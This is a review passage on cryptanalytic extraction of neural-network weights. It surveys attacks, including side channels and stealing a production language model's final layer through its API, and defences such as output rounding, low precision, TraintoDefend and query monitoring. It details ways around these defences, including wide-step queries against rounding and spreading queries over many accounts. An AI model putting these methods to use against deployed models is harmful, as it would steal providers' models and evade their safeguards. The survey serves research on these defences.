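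Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, choose sequences that make such a network behave like an ordinary layered one, whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. The recovered weights for the previous and current steps may list the neurons in different orders and at different scales, so the attacker has to align them. The researchers recovered ReLU networks with up to three recurrent layers, from either raw outputs or labels.

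### Measuring the hardware

An attacker with physical access to the device can learn which neurons are active without relying on the output. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) does this using a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions, which reveal the state of individual ReLUs. The attacker can then find critical points even if the device returns only a label, split the network at each activation function, and solve the linear parts separately. The first version of this work, *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024), reports that finding the signs required testing only one hypothesis per layer. The attack also worked with 32-bit numbers.

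The copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same label as the original 93.2% of the time. The copy of a shortened MobileNetv1, a convolutional network for small devices, did so 88.4% of the time. With measurements, the attacker can detect a neuron switching even when later layers would hide it, but must still find inputs on both sides of the switch.

Recovering weights from a chip's power consumption also requires diverse inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates this attack on a small convolutional network with noise-free measurements. Photographs gave much better results than uniformly random inputs, especially in deeper layers, probably because they produce more varied values there. Even 150,000 measurements did not recover every weight exactly, although 5,000 gave a copy about as accurate as the original. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer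 alone required more than ten million measurements.

### The distance to a whole language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed a language model's final layer through its public interface. This layer turns the model's last hidden values into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word). According to Shi and Fu, the attack used the probabilities of the top tokens and an option that lets users raise or lower chosen tokens' scores.

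The method uses linear algebra and doesn't depend on neurons switching on and off. In a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and two hidden values, every list of three scores is a combination of the two columns of the final weight matrix. All the lists therefore lie in one plane, which the attacker can find from the answers to a few different prompts. A real model has many more tokens than hidden values, so the number of linearly independent lists gives the number of hidden values, provided the prompts are varied enough to move the hidden values in every direction. The attacker recovers the matrix only up to an unknown change of basis, because multiplying it by any invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if the earlier layers compensate.

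No published attack has recovered the rest of a deployed language model. The strongest evidence that inner-layer weights can be recovered is Shi and Fu's attack on Qwen3-0.6B, which recovered about 6.7 million of the 9.4 million weights in a feed-forward block. The whole model has about 600 million weights, which is small by current standards. The complete attack in *Navigating the Deep* recovered networks of at most about 25,000 weights.

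Besides the size of language models, another obstacle is that an attacker can only send them tokens, and so can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure slope and curvature. Shi and Fu say a full attack would have to work out a block's inputs and outputs from the model's final answers, through attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) and all the other layers. They leave this problem unsolved.

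## Defences against weight recovery, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues named three defences that would easily break their attack: detecting it in progress, adding noise to the network's computation, and returning only the predicted label. They did not study these defences. Attackers have since recovered weights from small networks that return only labels. They have also succeeded against output rounding, which is similar to adding noise, unless the rounding is fairly coarse. Neither of the two studies that attacked defended networks tested random noise or detection, so their effectiveness is still unknown. A defender can also try to make neurons hard to tell apart, or refuse the unusual inputs that attackers rely on.

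### Hiding small changes in the output

Rounding can erase the tiny differences between outputs that attackers use to measure slopes. Tramèr and colleagues considered this defence in 2016. Rounding a service's probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attacks, but the attacks still did far better than retraining a copy on labels alone.

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the much more delicate attack of 2020. They rounded outputs to the nearest multiple of s = 2^(1−N), where N is a number of bits. Without effective rounding, the attack succeeded in eight of nine runs on small networks. With N = 32, which makes s about 0.0000000005, the attack failed in all nine. Users would not notice rounding this fine, so the defence seemed to have no drawback.

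But an attacker who knows about the rounding can query points that are farther apart. Suppose a service rounds the example network's output to the nearest 0.1. At (0, 2), the true output is 7 and the slope in the x direction is 2. An attacker who queries x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 gets 7.0 both times and would conclude that the slope is zero. At x = −1.93 and x = 1.93, the true outputs are 3.14 and 10.86, and the service returns 3.1 and 10.9. Dividing the difference by the distance gives a slope of 7.8/3.86, or about 2.02.

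Each answer is off by at most s/2, so the difference between two answers is off by at most s. If the attacker steps a distance R in each direction, the error in the slope is at most s/(2R). Wider steps give better estimates, as long as both inputs stay in the same linear region. In the example, neurons switch at x = −2 and x = 2, so the attacker can't step much further without leaving the region.

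The attack by Noman and colleagues starts with a small step and quadruples it until the answers at its two ends are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which keeps the error below about 1.6%. The attacker also queries the midpoint. If that answer isn't roughly halfway between the other two, the output must bend somewhere in between, so the attacker shortens the step. If the answers can't get 64 rounding steps apart within the region, the attacker accepts as few as four. Differences between slopes at neighbouring points then give the neurons' weights, as before.

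The table shows the results for two architectures with one hidden layer, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1, with three runs each.

| Bits N | Rounding step s | Average relative change in the output | Successful runs of the wide-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0000000005 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 0.000008 | not given | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | about 0.000005 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | about 0.001 | 0 of 6 |

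With coarser rounding, the attacker needs steps so wide that they no longer fit inside a linear region. More queries don't solve this problem. When rounding went from 18 bits to 16 on an 80-40-1 network, the attack's queries increased from 12 million to 32 million, yet the copy's error rose from 35% to 68%.

These successes are also much weaker than those of 2020, because Noman and colleagues counted any copy with an average relative error below 50% as a success. Even at 32 bits, their copy of the 80-40-1 network had an error of 12% after 7.7 million queries. The 2020 attack recovered a network with one more hidden layer almost exactly, using about a twentieth as many queries. Rounding therefore still makes the attack harder and the copy less accurate.

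Noman and colleagues conclude that a defender should use 16 bits or fewer, and they consider eight bits safe. Using 16 bits changes outputs by only about five parts in a million. But their preliminary run on a 10-15-15-1 network produced a copy with 11% error at eight bits, so a setting that protects one network may not protect another.

Rounding the weights is less effective than rounding the outputs. The original attack still worked on networks with 16-bit weights and failed only at about eight bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, and its outputs reveal the rounded weights just as precisely.

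### Labels and random noise

Attacks can recover weights even when a model returns only labels, which are an extreme form of rounding. For convolutional networks of unknown architecture, Liu and colleagues found that attackers obtain the same weight vectors from labels as from raw outputs. The main protection is the number of queries required, which runs to billions even for small networks and, Ito and colleagues argue, rises steeply with depth. Returning only labels also deprives ordinary users of confidence scores, which they may need to decide when to distrust a prediction.

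Random noise also makes slopes harder to measure, but an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging 10,000 answers reduces the error to about 0.0001. Noman and colleagues, who tested neither defence, point out that the same applies to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average.

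A provider could defeat averaging over repeated queries by always adding the same noise to the answer for a given input. The attacker could still query many slightly different inputs in one linear region and fit a straight line through the answers, provided the noise at different inputs is unrelated. Noise that doesn't average to zero would be harder to remove, but it would make the answers systematically wrong for ordinary users.

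### Lower arithmetic precision

Many networks already use 16-bit arithmetic because it is faster and needs less memory, so users may lose nothing from this protection. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains how 16-bit arithmetic hides small changes. In the common FP16 format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. The example network's output at (2, 2) is 11, so an attacker wouldn't see a change of 0.003 there.

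Low precision stops attacks that need tiny steps, but other methods can still succeed. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovered a complete transformer block, including its attention, feed-forward network and normalisation, and tested the same method in four number formats.

| Format | Largest relative error in the copy's output |
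|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0000000000000022 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000055 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.00107 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.00816 |

In the two 16-bit formats, the error is about as large as the gap between neighbouring numbers, so the copy is nearly as accurate as the format allows. The largest block had just over a million parameters.

For blocks with gated feed-forward networks, Zheng and colleagues calculated curvature from the weights of a wider student instead of measuring it from small differences. They trained the student on inputs that were further apart, and used the curvature to find the directions of the target's weights. They then adjusted all the parameters together to fit the target's outputs.

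The results show that 16-bit arithmetic alone doesn't keep weights secret. But the blocks were synthetic, and the attacker could choose the input vectors and see the full output vector for the last token, so the results don't show that an attacker could recover a deployed language model.

### Training neurons to switch together

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction, called TraintoDefend. It changes only the training, so the finished network runs as fast as before. The owner adds a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

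loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The task loss measures prediction errors, wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of two neurons, and the sum runs over selected pairs. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kurian and Aysu argue that neurons with similar weights switch on and off together. If two such neurons switch on between the attacker's two measurements, the slope jumps by gᵢ·wᵢ + gⱼ·wⱼ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the rates at which the network's output changes with each neuron's output. The attacker would then see a mixture of the weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ.

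The argument fails for their example of two neurons with identical weights. If both weight vectors are w, the jump is (gᵢ + gⱼ)·w, which still gives the right signature. The attacker can also replace the two neurons with one whose outgoing weights are the sums of the originals. Mixing can cause a wrong signature only if the weights are similar but not proportional.

Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on 13 network configurations against the attack by Foerster and colleagues. The attack took between 14 minutes and four hours on the unprotected networks, but did not succeed within 48 hours on any of the protected ones. On the seven networks trained on MNIST, accuracy changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. Kurian and Aysu suggested that protecting the first layer might be enough, because the attacker needs it to recover the other layers.

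They also estimated the attack's chance of success as the share of inputs that lie between two neurons' surfaces, where one neuron is active and the other isn't. For one network, the defence reduced this share from 0.74 to 0.0017. But attackers don't rely on random inputs landing between the surfaces, because they can search along a line that crosses both, find each crossing separately, and measure close to it.

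Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that their defence doesn't improve theoretical security. They also noticed that the attack kept finding fewer groups of matching signatures than there were neurons, and took this as a sign that some neurons shared a signature.

### Why similar neurons still switch separately

In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues broke the defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They first worked out when a measurement crosses two surfaces at once. Suppose x is a critical point of one first-layer neuron, and the attacker queries x + εd and x − εd, where d is a direction and ε the step size. If another neuron has weights w and pre-activation z at x, its pre-activations at the two ends are

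z + ε·(w·d) and z − ε·(w·d).

These have opposite signs exactly when

|z| < ε·|w·d|.

The attacker can make the right-hand side as small as needed by shortening the step. Unless x lies on both surfaces, a short enough step crosses only one of them.

For example, take neuron 3, whose pre-activation is 0.5x + 2y − 5, and add a similar neuron with the pre-activation 0.5x + 2.1y − 5.2. At (6, 1), neuron 3 is at its switching point, while the added neuron's pre-activation is −0.1. A step of size ε in the y direction changes the added neuron's pre-activation by 2.1ε, so the measurement crosses both neurons' switching lines only if ε is more than about 0.048. With a step of 0.01, the attacker measures neuron 3 alone. The two lines meet at (2, 2), but the attacker can easily avoid that point.

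Wu and colleagues checked how often such double crossings happen in six protected MNIST networks. They ran the usual search for critical points, tried 1,571 directions at each point, and used the networks' actual weights to see which neurons switched. This gave about 1.6 million measurements for each step size. They found no double crossings at steps of 10⁻⁵·⁵, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴·⁵. At 10⁻⁴, they found 15, all in the same network. At 10⁻³, double crossings appeared in all six networks, but occurred in only about 1% of the measurements.

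### Grouping the signatures correctly

The old attack measured the right signatures but grouped them wrongly. With 784 inputs, the program assigns two signatures to the same neuron if ten entries agree after scaling, even if the other 774 differ. TraintoDefend makes such partial agreement more common. One false match also merges two whole groups, because the program groups all signatures that are linked, directly or indirectly.

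Wu and colleagues found no false links in unprotected networks with first layers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons. In the protected versions, they found 83, 337, 12,338 and 50,074 false links, respectively, and every first-layer neuron ended up in a wrong group. The old program collected more critical points, but that couldn't correct a faulty matching rule.

Their replacement, SimBreak, compares all the entries that two signatures share. It finds the single factor that brings the second signature closest to the first, then divides the remaining difference by the length of the first. For example, (2, 4, 6, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 5) match on three entries when the second is doubled, so a rule that required only three matches would merge them. The best factor is about 0.85, which leaves a difference equal to 71% of the first signature's length. For two accurate measurements of the same neuron, this ratio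 would be close to zero.

SimBreak also checks that the same factor fits the biases. This separates neurons whose weights point in the same direction but whose surfaces lie in different places, such as 0.5x + 2y = 5 and 0.5x + 2y = 6.

The attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks with the new rule, and none with the old one. The largest relative error with the new rule was about 0.0000002. The attack needed only about 27 critical points for the network with eight first-layer neurons and about 200 for the one with 64.

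Wu and colleagues recovered only first-layer signatures, not signs or later layers, so they have not shown that an attacker can copy a whole protected network. Signs could still be harder to find when neurons have similar weights, since Foerster and colleagues found that the neuron wiggle struggles with such neurons. But the protected networks have 784 inputs and at most 64 first-layer neurons, so an attacker should usually be able to find a neuron's sign by changing its pre-activation alone. When neurons are very similar, this requires larger steps or more precise measurements.

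A larger λ would make the neurons even more alike, but neurons with nearly the same weights and biases compute nearly the same thing, so a strong enough penalty would make much of the layer redundant and reduce accuracy.

### Restricting the inputs

Many attacks need inputs that no ordinary user would send, such as points far outside the range of normal images. If a service rejects these, some neurons may stay on the same side of their threshold for every permitted input. Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker can't separately identify feed-forward neurons that do this.

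This defence protects the exact weights better than it protects the function they compute. As in the label-only attacks, an attacker can work around neurons that never switch and still build a copy that matches the original on every input the service accepts.

A provider can also limit how finely inputs vary. If each pixel must take one of 256 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, the smallest change to a pixel is about 0.004. This is larger than any step Wu and colleagues tested, and double crossings had already begun to appear in every protected network at a step of 0.001. TraintoDefend might therefore work better on a service that accepts only ordinary image files, although the attacker could look for critical points where similar neurons switch further apart.

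Such limits have little effect on ordinary users who send only standard images. A stricter filter could also reject images with heavy noise, which Beiser and colleagues needed to recover a 512-neuron network accurately. But it might also reject legitimate inputs that look unusual, such as poor photographs or medical scans.

### Monitoring and limiting queries

Attackers often send long series of nearly identical inputs, or many points along a straight line, so a provider could look for these patterns. It could also limit queries. At one query per second, the three million queries for the largest network recovered in 2020 would take 35 days, and the roughly five billion for the complete label-only attack on a small network would take almost 160 years. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could send the five billion in about two months, unless the provider noticed the accounts were working together.

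Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with query limits or audits, because rounding forces the attacker to make more queries. The combination seems sensible, but they didn't test it. Wu and colleagues explicitly excluded monitoring, query filters, rate limits and changes to the outputs, so their attack doesn't show whether these defences work.

Monitoring may also miss some methods. The wide-step attack spaces its inputs further apart, and an attacker who trains a student can use noisy images prepared in advance. A detector sensitive enough to catch these might also flag customers who process video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical. Strict limits would slow businesses that send many legitimate queries. Monitoring would also require providers to keep and compare inputs that customers may consider private.

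Some services can't inspect queries because they use secure inference, in which cryptography hides a customer's inputs from the network's owner. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that research on secure inference had assumed a network's outputs don't reveal its weights, and that their attack disproved this assumption.
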